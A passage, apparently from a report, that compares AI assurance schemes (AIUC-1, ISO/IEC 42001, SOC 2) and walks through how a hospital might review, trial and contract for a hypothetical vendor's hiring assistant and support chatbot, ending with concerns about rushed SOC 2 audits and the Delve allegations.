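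The product can also change between tests. Odell made 120 changes in its first SOC 2 period, or about 30 a quarter. AIUC advises financial institutions to reassess an agent after material changes to its model, instructions, tools or permissions. This is sensible, but somebody at Odell has to recognise which of the 30 changes are material. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should also ask for the latest quarterly results.

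### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. He also compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

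AIUC charges the companies it certifies, as SOC 2 auditors and ISO certifiers do, but it differs from them in the roles it combines. It helps vendors close gaps before testing the same agents, whereas international rules forbid a certification body to advise a company on the management system it will certify. AIUC also accredits its own auditors, while the firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 are accredited by an outside body. arc42's *AIUC-1* describes the scheme as a commercial initiative driven by a single small company.

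The Cloud Security Alliance lists outside technical contributors to AIUC's standard, including some from Stanford, MIT and the research organisation MITRE. Their involvement should make it harder for AIUC to write a standard that suits only itself, although some contributors have interests of their own. For example, the automation software company UiPath is both a founding contributor and a certificate holder, according to CIO Influence.

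AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since losses on certified agents would directly affect AIUC. Neely (2026) goes further in *AIUC $40m*, a post about the company's latest funding, arguing that "the premium becomes the audit" because an insurer that must price the risk of data leaks and manipulated agents will discipline vendors faster than a framework can.

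This argument has some merit, since a SOC 2 auditor that misses a weak refund control doesn't pay for the refunds. But the incentive works only if the expected claims exceed what AIUC earns from passing a weak agent. Suppose AIUC would earn €40,000 in fees and premiums, and the weakness adds a 1% chance of a €2 million claim. The expected loss is €20,000, so AIUC would still profit, before counting the damage to its reputation. If a certified vendor doesn't buy the insurance, there is no insured loss. AIUC also provides the insurance through Lloyd's of London, so other insurers may bear some of the losses.

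Insurance also reflects only harms that lead to a claim. A shop that loses €30,000 to false refunds will notice and file a claim. A nurse whom the ranking assistant wrongly rejects probably won't find out, so even 240 such rejections might cost the insurer nothing. The founders' argument is therefore much stronger for the chatbot than for the ranking assistant.

### The joint offering with the AICPA

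In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) describes it as combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 assurance for AI agents. Bramwell reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

At Odell, SOC 2 would cover the company's controls, and AIUC-1 would add the limits on refunds and the attempts to get around them. An accounting firm that is also an AIUC-1 auditor, such as Sensiba, could in principle use much of the same evidence for both, but AIUC's standard procedure leaves the technical tests to AIUC itself.

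A buyer should check what the accountant's opinion covers. If it lists AIUC-1 among the criteria, as an attestation under STAR for AI lists the matrix, the accountant is also responsible for an opinion on the AIUC-1 controls. If it lists only the Trust Services Criteria, the buyer has an accountant's opinion on the company and a startup's certificate for the agent, which deserve different levels of trust even if they are delivered together. In either case, the opinion provides no assurance about AIUC's attacks unless the accountant examined them.

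Whether the review is the "first" depends on what counts as comprehensive. In late 2025 the Journal of Accountancy reported that accountants evaluating AI still had no comprehensive framework. But the Cloud Security Alliance's attestation route also combines AI controls with SOC 2, and PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems* advertises an "AI Risk Report" under AICPA standards. The repeated attacks on the product distinguish AIUC-1 from the Alliance's route.

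The AICPA's name will probably help AIUC-1 with buyers who already trust SOC 2. AIUC-1 also gives vendors an option before the new SOC 2 criteria, which are still in draft, take effect. The partnership doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, because the AICPA has authority over accountants, not insurers, and an insurer's incentives stay the same whoever its partner is.

### No legal standing under the AI Act

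None of these three schemes is a harmonised standard under the AI Act, so following one gives a vendor no presumption of conformity. Under Article 42, systems certified under an official EU cybersecurity scheme are separately presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but none of the three is such a scheme.

An auditor for one of these schemes can't replace a notified body either. BSI's Dutch company is a notified body for medical devices, but when BSI audits a vendor for AIUC-1, it acts for a private scheme.

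The marketing could mislead a hurried buyer. Sensiba writes that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" frameworks including the Act, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* says the standard is built on the Act, among other sources. At most, these claims mean some of AIUC-1's controls resemble the Act's requirements. Odell would still have to test the ranking assistant, write the technical file and sign the declaration itself.

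The test results can still be useful in that file. If outside testers hid text in 500 CVs and no CV fooled the assistant, Odell could report this under robustness and cybersecurity. An authority could give the result weight based on the testers' methods, but AIUC's certificate wouldn't oblige the authority to accept it.

### Which scheme suits which product

In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC proposes defining an agent as software that pursues a goal set by someone else and can choose and carry out actions with some autonomy. The chatbot that issues refunds fits this definition. The ranking assistant, which scores applications and writes short explanations, arguably doesn't. But Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define an agent and lets the vendor decide what to certify, so Odell could probably submit the assistant anyway. The attacks would be a useful test of how the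 assistant handles hidden text, but they wouldn't show whether it rejects nurses who trained outside the EU more often than other nurses.

Agreed-upon procedures come closer to answering that question. In this kind of engagement, Odell specifies the checks it wants, and an accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* lists recalculating a model's accuracy figures on a sample as one possible check. An accountant could use the saved scores of Odell's 1,000 qualified applicants to confirm that 31 fell below the cut-off of 35. The accountant could also confirm the count of 14 wrongful rejections among the 470 who trained outside the EU. The hospital would then know that Odell had counted correctly, but would have to judge for itself whether a 3% rate of wrongful rejections was acceptable and whether those applicants resembled its own.

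HITRUST (2025), an organisation best known in American health care, offers a narrower one-year certificate for AI security. The hospital couldn't use it to check whether the ranking was accurate.

If no buyer insisted on a particular scheme, Odell could reasonably buy AIUC-1 for the chatbot and ISO/IEC 42001 plus agreed-upon procedures for the ranking assistant.

| Scheme | Support chatbot | Ranking assistant |
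|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Lower priority, because shops mainly need to know whether customers can manipulate the chatbot | Good choice, because Odell must assess the effects on applicants, and much of the work overlaps with the AI Act's quality management duties |
| AI Controls Matrix, joined to SOC 2 | Good alternative if shops want one report with every exception listed | Useful for checking changes and data protection, but sets no error limit |
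| AIUC-1 | Best choice, because the chatbot can pay out money and anyone can try to trick it | Poor fit, because the main risk is wrongful rejection, not unauthorised action |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Rarely worth the cost, because the main risk comes from new attacks and not from miscounted results | Good addition, because an accountant can recount wrongful rejections overall and by group |

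## How buyers use safety evidence to approve or refuse a purchase

Odell's certificates and test results help it sell only if a buyer accepts them. Suppose the hospital in Lyon considers buying both products in January 2028, just after Odell launches the new version of the ranking assistant. The hospital wants the assistant to help it hire nurses and the support chatbot for its website, where patients ask about bills, parking and visiting hours.

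### Why buyers ask

Since December 2027, Article 26 of the AI Act has imposed duties on the buyer of a high-risk system. The hospital must use the assistant as Odell's instructions describe and appoint overseers with the training and authority to overrule it. It must also monitor the assistant and ensure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the hospital has reason to think that the assistant endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the assistant and inform Odell and the national authority. The maximum fine for a breach is the same as for a vendor, although each country decides how far fines apply to public bodies.

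The hospital needs information from Odell to do this. For example, a recruiter who doesn't know that Odell tested the assistant only on applications in French won't think to double-check a CV in Portuguese.

Article 27 also requires some buyers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do this before they first use most systems on the Annex III list. The same rule applies to any buyer that uses AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. The hospital almost certainly has to complete an assessment, but a shoe shop that ranks applicants with the same software does not.

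In the assessment, the hospital describes how and how often it will use the assistant, whom the assistant will affect and what harm they could suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the assistant and how applicants can complain. The hospital must take account of Odell's instructions for use when it assesses the harm, so the error rate from Odell's tests for nurses who trained outside the EU goes almost directly into the assessment. The hospital then sends the results to the national authority.

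Other laws apply to both products. Under the GDPR, the hospital may use only suppliers that give sufficient guarantees about how they handle personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks in the EU to vet their technology suppliers and to include rights of inspection and audit in contracts for important functions.

American insurers may soon face detailed questions about AI from state regulators. *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026), from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), is a draft set of forms those regulators would use to examine how insurers use AI. NAIC planned to pilot the forms from March to September 2026 and consider adopting them in November. An insurer that expects such an examination will probably pass many of the questions on to its vendors.

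Buyers also ask for safety evidence because they may be liable for harm the system causes. A rejected nurse who suspects discrimination will usually sue the hospital, because the hospital decided whom to hire. Buyers can't easily blame a chatbot for its mistakes either. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about a bereavement fare. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but people can claim under them only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, not for a job they didn't get. If the hospital has to pay a nurse, it will rely mainly on its contract with Odell to recover money from the company.

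### Intake and risk tier

The review starts with a short form. The department that wants the product describes what it will do, whose data it will access, and whether it can act without a person involved. The department also states whether a mistake could harm someone's health or cause them to lose money or a job. These answers determine the product's risk tier, which sets how much evidence the hospital requests.

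| Tier | Typical product | What the hospital asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that corrects spelling in the staff newsletter | Data protection terms |
| Medium | A chatbot that talks to the public but makes no decisions about them | A questionnaire, a SOC 2 report and the results of attacks on the product |
| High | A system that affects health, money or jobs, or that is high-risk under the AI Act | The same, plus AI Act documents, results by group and a trial on the hospital's own data |

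The ranking assistant is in the high tier. The chatbot is in the medium tier only if the hospital keeps its purpose narrow, because patients will ask it whether their chest pain is serious, and Annex III lists systems that sort emergency patients by urgency.

An intake form covers only products that somebody submits, so it can miss AI features that a vendor adds to software the hospital bought years ago. The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT), a questionnaire for universities, partly avoids this problem. Its AI section opens if the vendor already uses AI or plans to within 12 months, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*. A buyer can also require the vendor to report new AI features during the contract.

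### Questionnaires that ask for results, and those that don't

Standard questionnaires save vendors from answering a different set of questions for every customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) is designed for self-assessment against the AI Controls Matrix, but buyers can also use it to assess vendors. The controls include "Establish audit policies" and "Implement model integrity checks". If Odell checks its model every Monday, it can truthfully report that it has implemented the second control, even if the checks find problems.

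HECVAT added questions about AI in its fourth version, announced in *HECVAT 4* (2025) by EDUCAUSE, an American association for technology in higher education. State of AI counts 32 such questions, and the University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT for any product that includes AI. Universities use HECVAT to ask whether a vendor has identified and measured its AI risks and whether it can switch off the AI features after an incident, but the vendor can answer yes to both questions without giving any figures.

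Large companies often use the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG) from Shared Assessments, a membership organisation for people who manage supplier risk. The compliance software company OneTrust now owns Shared Assessments, although *Preserving Trust* (2026), published by Shared Assessments, promises that the organisation will stay independent. SIG has had an AI section since its 2024 edition. Mitratech's *SIG 2024* lists accuracy, reliability and fairness among the concerns behind the section, and links it to the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST. The 2026 edition also refers to ISO/IEC 42001, according to Shared Assessments. Neither the NIST framework nor ISO/IEC 42001 sets a limit on errors, so questions based on them are likely to be about procedures.

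The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies buy technology, comes closer to asking for test results. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) lists extra items that an agency may request when it buys a language model, including "Results of bias evaluations conducted by the vendor and the methodology".

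| Document | What the buyer asks about | Can a vendor answer without test results? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-CAIQ | Whether controls exist, such as integrity checks on the model | Yes |
| HECVAT 4 | Whether the vendor has measured its AI risks | Yes, with a plain yes |
| SIG | AI governance, with links to ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework | Probably, for most questions |
| OMB's minimum list | A summary card for the model, system or data | Often not, because such cards usually include benchmark scores |
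| OMB's optional list | Bias results, methods and benchmark scores | No |

The hospital could add a few questions of its own, such as "In your latest test, how many qualified applicants who trained outside the EU scored below the cut-off, out of how many, and on which version?" Odell can answer that it was 14 of 470 on version 3.0. A vendor that never ran the test would have to leave the answer blank or give a false one in writing. "Do you test for bias?" is a poor question because nearly every vendor will say yes.

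### Microsoft's gate for its suppliers

Under Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), every supplier in the programme has a status of Green or Red, and Microsoft's purchasing tools check for Green before a deal can go ahead. Each year the supplier has 90 days to state that it complies with Microsoft's data protection requirements. If it misses the deadline, its status turns Red and Microsoft can't process new purchase orders that fall under the programme. Programme staff may not grant extensions.

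Suppose Odell wanted to sell the ranking assistant to Microsoft. The assistant would hold candidates' résumés, which Microsoft counts as personal data, on a cloud company's servers. Besides its own statement, Odell would need an independent assessment of its security and privacy, or ISO certificates instead. It would also need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the online service. For the AI, it would need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or an independent assessment against Section K of the requirements, which covers AI systems. Odell's SOC 2 report could count only towards the security section, and only if it contained no qualifications.

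Odell would have to pay for the assessment. The assessor's letter to Microsoft cannot list any unmet requirements, so Odell must fix every problem before submitting it. As a result, Microsoft doesn't get the history that a SOC 2 report preserves. For example, the letter might not reveal that Odell had skipped its release tests until the week before the assessment.

Microsoft's AI rules for suppliers became lighter in March 2026. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) lists the changes, which cut the total number of requirements from 67 to 63. Microsoft added a ban on prohibited AI practices. It no longer requires suppliers to red-team AI systems and address vulnerabilities before deployment, or to identify and disclose demographic groups that an AI system might serve badly. Sefchick (2026), in *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates*, reassures suppliers that most requirements remain familiar.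 But for a product like the ranking assistant, the two removed requirements were among the most useful, because they concerned what the system does to people. Suppliers must still assess risks, but Odell could do that without red-teaming the assistant or comparing how it treats different groups of applicants.

### The evidence request and the buyer's own trial

After reading Odell's answers, the hospital asks for the supporting documents. It can already read the assistant's instructions for use and declaration of conformity in the EU database, but it has no general right to see the test reports in the technical file. Odell may share those reports only if the hospital signs a confidentiality agreement.

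The hospital should first check the evidence that could end the review soonest. If there were no results for French nursing applications, the hospital could refuse the purchase without reading Odell's SOC 2 report. A missing document need not lead to refusal, however, if other evidence fills the gap. For example, the training data is unknown, but Odell's results on French nursing CVs make up for that.

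A trial shows how the product works with the buyer's own data. The hospital takes the 400 applications from its last round of nursing recruitment. Two recruiters who didn't work on that round read all of them without seeing any scores and judge 120 applicants to be qualified. The assistant then scores the same applications and puts 9 of the 120 (7.5%) below the cut-off.

That is more than twice the 3.1% in Odell's instructions. The trial is small, but if the true rate were 3.1%, nine or more wrongful rejections would happen less than 2% of the time. The recruiters find the same fault in six of the nine applications. The hospital's form prints the nurse's licence number in a narrow box, so the number runs onto a second line, and Odell's software reads only the first. Odell had never seen the form, so its tests could not have found the problem.

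After Odell corrects the software, only three of the 120 applications score below the cut-off. Odell studied these applications to fix the fault, so the hospital should repeat the comparison on the next recruitment round before relying on the scores.

The trial took the two recruiters about a week of reading, and the hospital needed a data protection agreement with Odell before it could send real CVs. That much work makes sense for the high tier but would be excessive for a spelling checker.

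The chatbot needs less work. Hospital staff ask it 300 questions over two days, including 40 medical ones that it should pass to a nurse. It answers four of those itself, and in one reply it tells a patient that a swollen leg after surgery is normal, although swelling can be a sign of a dangerous blood clot. After Odell adds a filter, the staff ask another 100 medical questions, and the chatbot passes all of them to a nurse.

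### The decision on each product

The hospital reaches different decisions on the two products.

| | Support chatbot | Ranking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tier | Medium | High |
| Evidence requested | Questionnaire, SOC 2 report, results of the latest attacks | The same questionnaire and report, plus instructions for use, declaration of conformity and test records by group |
| Gap in the evidence | No tests with medical questions | No tests with the hospital's own form |
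| Result of the trial | Answered 4 of 40 medical questions, then none of 100 after the fix | Wrongly rejected 9 of 120 qualified applicants, then 3 after the fix |
| Decision | Approved, without the refund function | Approved for nurses, with conditions; refused for doctors |

The hospital sets two conditions for approving the assistant. Recruiters must read 20 randomly chosen low-scoring applications in each round, and they must repeat the trial on new applicants before the scores affect anyone. Each condition needs a named person and a deadline. Otherwise, nobody will notice when a busy recruiter stops reading the extra applications, and the approval will in effect be unconditional.

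The hospital also needs someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk. The purchasing department can establish that the assistant wrongly rejects about 3% of qualified nurses, but the head of nursing should decide whether that is tolerable, since she will have to run the wards without them.

The hospital refuses to use the assistant for doctors' applications because Odell has no results for them, and its instructions give figures only for nurses. The assistant might rank doctors well, but the hospital has no evidence that it does. The hospital tells Odell which tests would change the decision, so Odell can judge whether the extra sales would justify the cost of testing.

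### Contract terms that turn evidence into obligations

A favourable answer in a questionnaire may have little legal force after the hospital signs, because software contracts often include a clause saying that the written agreement replaces everything the parties said earlier. The hospital therefore attaches Odell's answers and test records to the contract and turns the important ones into contractual promises.

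| Term | Wording that promises little | Wording that the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | The assistant meets industry standards of fairness | The assistant wrongly rejects at most 5% of qualified nurses, overall and among those who trained outside the EU, measured as in the attached test record |
| Notice of changes | Odell announces major updates on its website | Odell gives 30 days' notice of a new model, and of any other change that moves more than 2% of an agreed set of applications across the cut-off |
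| Audit | The hospital may audit Odell on reasonable request | The hospital may run 1,000 test applications a year through the version its recruiters use |
| Incident notice | Odell reports security breaches | Odell reports security breaches, and any measured error rate above 5%, within 72 hours |

The notice term is difficult to write. Odell made 120 changes in a year, so announcing every one would send the hospital a notice about every three days, and it would soon stop reading them. Announcing only new models would leave out the reworded instructions that Odell introduces in March 2028, which raise wrongful rejections to 12%. The 2% trigger avoids both problems because it depends on how a change affects the scores.

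A warranty also needs a remedy. The hospital would struggle to prove that a high error rate cost it anything, because a nurse losing a job doesn't show up in its accounts. It could instead negotiate a fixed fee reduction, the right to suspend the assistant and, if Odell doesn't fix the problem within 60 days, the right to end the contract. Odell will probably insist on capping its liability. If the cap is a year's fees of €40,000, the hospital will bear most of the cost of a large discrimination case.

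Odell can keep these promises only if the model's developer cooperates. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them, which Odell should use to get a fixed model version, notice of its retirement and reports of known faults. The exception for free and open-source components doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the developer can't avoid an agreement by making its model free and open-source. The AI Office may recommend voluntary template terms for these agreements.

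The hospital isn't a party to Odell's agreement with the developer and can't enforce it. If the hospital wants 72 hours' notice of a fault in the model, it has to get that promise from Odell. Before making the promise, Odell should make sure the developer will tell Odell about faults in time.

Renewal gives the hospital its best chance to improve weak terms, since Odell wants to keep the customer. The hospital should ask what changed during the year, whether recruiters met the conditions and whether all the promised reports arrived. If the assistant now uses a new model, the original trial provides little evidence about the version up for renewal.

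### Public buyers in the United States

Governments publish their purchasing terms, so anyone can see what evidence they require. In April 2025, OMB issued M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. These two memoranda replaced the previous administration's (Department of Energy, 2026). M-25-21 requires agencies to test an AI system before they use it for certain high-impact purposes.

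Vought's memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It covers any language model an agency buys, and agencies must also request information when a model is part of a larger product. At a minimum, the vendor provides its acceptable use policy, a summary card, resources for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also request bias results, benchmark scores and information about red-teaming if it thinks it needs them. The agency should make the contractual requirements a condition of payment where relevant, so that it can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a problem.

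"Bias" here means ideological bias. M-26-04 implements an executive order against what the order calls "woke AI", and its two principles are truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Vought's example of a bias evaluation uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A model that ranks applicants differently because of their names could pass that evaluation, and Odell's comparison of male and female applicants would not obviously answer the agency's question.

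The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has a more demanding clause. GSA adopted it as a class deviation, a departure from its regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides any conflicting terms of service and requires contractors to report material violations within 72 hours.

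Under this clause, the government can run automated benchmarks on the same system its users have, so it doesn't have to rely on the vendor's own results. Zava (2026) points to this right in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. The contractor must use its best efforts to provide the tools, and the government can suspend use of the model at any time.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. Zava recommends that private buyers copy this arrangement, but notes that it is weaker when another company controls the retirement date. In that case, the contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the new model.

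Zava gives a real example of how little time that can leave. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified customers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. If Odell had used that model and the hospital had wanted 30 days with both versions, Odell would have had 31 days to adapt the assistant, test it on 1,000 applications and approve the result.

The clause also requires contractors to report, within seven days, any material change that makes the model less truthful or weakens its safeguards. But the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. Odell's release test passed the version that wrongly rejected 12% of qualified nurses, so Odell would have had nothing to report. Because the notice term depends on the vendor's testing, the agency still needs its own benchmarks.

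The government reserves the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she supports testing for bias but that nobody knows exactly what this phrase means. A vendor cannot prepare for a test if the buyer can decide afterwards what counts as failure.

### The EU's model clauses, and where each document stands

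Public buyers in the EU can use model contractual clauses from a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission. The clauses are voluntary, with a full version for high-risk systems and a light version for others. The full version turns the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy into promises from the vendor to the buyer. With these clauses in the contract, the hospital could make a claim itself if Odell broke those requirements, instead of only being able to complain to an authority.

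The clauses do not set an error limit, so the hospital would still have to write in the 5%. The parties must also settle payment and liability elsewhere. The latest full revision of the clauses appeared in March 2025, before the July 2026 amendments, so a buyer should check the clauses' references against the amended Act.

| Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| OMB memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Current policy for federal agencies |
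| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | In force until 11 December 2027, unless OMB extends it |
| GSA's AI clause | In effect since 19 October 2026 as a class deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow |
| EU model clauses for AI | Voluntary; the March 2025 revision predates the amended AI Act |

### How often missing evidence delays or stops a sale

At Microsoft, missing evidence stops a purchase automatically, but the programme guide doesn't give the number of suppliers that turn Red. For buyers in general, the available figures are poor and come mostly from websites and companies with something to sell.

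State of AI, a website with no named author, estimates that a vendor spends 20 to 40 hours on each questionnaire and that questionnaires add four to eight weeks to a deal. Both figures are plausible, but neither measures how many buyers abandoned a purchase. A deal might have taken those extra weeks anyway while lawyers negotiated the price.

A September 2025 survey of 136 organisations gives some indication of how many buyers ask for safety evidence at all. Ethisphere, which sells ethics assessments, ran it with the reporting-software company SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence* reports the results. Only 15% of the organisations had AI clauses in their vendor codes of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half of their vendors. State of AI concludes that 85% lack adequate safeguards, which goes too far, because a company can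 ask about AI in a questionnaire without mentioning it in a code of conduct. It also predicts that 70% will require evidence by 2027, but the survey can't establish that.

For higher education, SaltyCloud reports a much larger share, with 63% of institutions considering AI in purchasing or planning to. The two results are hard to compare because the 63% includes universities that don't yet ask for anything, and buyers can ask about AI in places other than a code of conduct.

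A better study would follow a few hundred purchases from intake to signature and record which evidence was missing, how long each stage took and what the buyer decided. It would also need to separate refusals over safety evidence from deals that failed over price, since salespeople may blame the questionnaire for a sale they lost for other reasons.

### Whether gates favour large suppliers

Small vendors complain that these reviews protect their bigger competitors. Much of the work and expense doesn't depend on a company's size. If Odell answers 40 questionnaires a year, and each takes the 20 to 40 hours given in State of AI, it spends 800 to 1,600 hours, up to a full year's work for one person. Those hours would be a negligible share of staff time at a company with 12,000 employees. Odell must also pay for its auditors and certificates before it knows whether a buyer will sign.

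Contractors have made similar complaints about GSA's clause. In August 2026 the Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, asked for lighter compliance burdens and a phased timetable. It also called some obligations unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After GSA published the final text, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still thought parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public market. Large companies objected too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir among the critics of the June draft.

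Defenders of these reviews can reply that a wrongly rejected nurse is harmed just as much when the vendor is small. Without evidence, a cautious buyer would also probably choose a vendor it already knows. Odell can reuse one SOC 2 report and one completed AI-CAIQ with many customers, and its 3.1% error rate could win it a sale against a famous competitor that refuses to publish its own.

The complaint is strongest against buyers who accept only particular certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs Odell a larger share of its turnover than it costs a large vendor, and it doesn't show whose product ranks nurses better. The buyer can learn that by testing the products on its own applications, and it pays for much of that testing itself. A hospital that wants small vendors to have a fair chance should therefore keep the requirements for low-risk products short, accept equivalent evidence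 in place of a named certificate, and ask for expensive documents only after the trial.

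## Checking whether the evidence can be relied on

The hospital in Lyon chose Odell's products partly because of a SOC 2 report and test results that Odell had produced or paid for. Such documents can be false, but more often they are accurate and concern an older version, a different product or an easier test than the reader assumes.

### Reading a SOC 2 report in order

A Type 2 report opens with the auditor's opinion, followed by management's assertion, the description of the system, and a long table of controls with the auditor's tests and results. The company may add its own comments at the end. The hospital can read Odell's report in eight steps.

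| Step | What the hospital looks for | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opinion | Type 1 or Type 2, and whether the opinion is unmodified | An auditor who found the controls adequate except for the testing of changes |
| 2. Auditor | The firm's licence, peer review and ties to software companies | A firm that signs more reports than its staff could examine |
| 3. Period | 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027 | A report that ended before the current product existed |
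| 4. System boundary | The products and components in the description | A report on the chatbot, offered as evidence about the ranking assistant |
| 5. Categories | Security, confidentiality and processing integrity | A report on security alone, for which nobody checked that every application got a score |
| 6. Carved-out subcontractors | The model's developer and the cloud company | CVs that go to a company no auditor has examined |
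| 7. Controls left to the customer | Closing the accounts of recruiters who leave | A gap at the hospital itself |
| 8. Exceptions and management's replies | The two changes without test results, and what Odell did about them | A control that failed, with an excuse instead of a repair |

The report's period ended three months before Odell launched version 3.0 of the assistant in January 2028, so the auditor examined how Odell managed the previous version. Vendors often cover such gaps with a bridge letter, in which management states that nothing important has changed since the report. No accountant examines that letter, and Odell could hardly make that statement after replacing the language model. The hospital should ask for the test result and approval for version 3.0 instead.

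The dates of carved-out companies' reports need a similar check. If the period covered by the developer's own SOC 2 report ended in December 2026, the report covers only the first three months of Odell's period. The hospital can ask Odell what it did to check on the developer during the other nine months.

Finally, the hospital should judge whether it could verify management's reply. "We have reminded staff of the procedure" commits management to very little, whereas Odell can demonstrate on a video call that "Since 15 October, our release software has blocked any change without a stored test result." The hospital should also check the column of tests, because a test that consisted only of inquiry proves little.

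### Checking the auditor

Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) points readers to an AICPA database that shows each accounting firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review. Plante Moran also considers it reasonable to ask for the peer review report and to ask whether the auditor has ties to a company that sells compliance software.

Enrolment in peer review proves little about a new firm. Delaware requires a firm to have a review every three years to renew its licence, according to the Delaware Division of Professional Regulation's *Peer Review Program Information*. But a firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols, as Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* explains. A new firm that signs 20 reports a month could therefore issue 360 before its first review is due.

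An auditor's ties to compliance software companies matter because many vendors buy the software that collects evidence for their examination from a company that also introduces them to an auditor. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten the auditor's independence. The software company may supply a large share of the auditor's clients, set the examination fee as part of a package, impose a deadline, or sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client. Guaranteeing a "clean audit" may also break the profession's advertising rules, which still apply to the auditor when the software company makes the promise.

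A buyer can spot some of this from outside. If the software company's website offers a finished report by a set date at a fixed price, the hospital should ask Odell who decided how much work the examination needed.

### The 2026 warnings about "fast and easy" reports

In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reported that dozens of software companies were promising SOC 2 "compliance" in weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign an opinion, so some have built networks of firms, often small ones, that can. Their marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 Working Group, sees signs that this speed may be reducing quality and objectivity.

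The software companies reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient, and experienced auditors acknowledge that this is partly true. A tool that copies the list of users directly from Odell's server provides better evidence than a screenshot Odell selected. But a tool becomes a problem when its schedule determines how much the auditor examines.

In May, the AICPA's Peer Review Board alerted its reviewers that some SOC 2 engagements had the same reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. The Board considers such an engagement "nonconforming", meaning it materially fails professional standards. It also warned that reviewing a single file is often insufficient. A reviewer may not notice that a report was copied without comparing it with another.

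Reviewers who suspect a problem may therefore select several engagements, often about five, led by different partners, and compare them. This is better at detecting wholesale copying than occasional carelessness. If a firm had issued 360 reports and done ten of them badly, a random selection of five would miss all ten about 87% of the time. AICPA staff planned to contact reviewers before scheduled reviews, starting on 1 June, and the AICPA is exploring a quality badge for participating firms.

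Large buyers can make the same comparison, because they hold reports from many suppliers. Suppose the hospital's payroll company used the same auditor as Odell. The two reports will share some standard language, but only Odell's risk assessment should mention hidden text in CVs. If both list the same ten risks, the auditor probably didn't consider the particular risks of either company.

### The allegations against Delve

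The most serious accusations concern Delve, an American company founded in 2023 that sells compliance software. In December 2025, somebody emailed several hundred of its customers to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential draft reports had been publicly accessible. DeepDelver, an anonymous author who describes working for one of those customers, then analysed the leaked files and alleged in *Delve* (2026) that Delve itself wrote the auditors' conclusions.

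The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, mostly or entirely drafts. By DeepDelver's count, 493 contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Some drafts had test results and a favourable opinion before the customer had described its own system. All 259 Type 2 reports stated that the auditor could not test four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to these reports, none of the companies had lost a customer or changed the roles of key staff during the audit period, which DeepDelver gives as three months.

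If each company independently had a 95% chance of losing no customers in the period, the chance that all 259 lost none would be about two in a million. Even at 99%, it would be only about 7%. It is therefore more plausible that the text came from a template than that all 259 companies happened to keep every customer.

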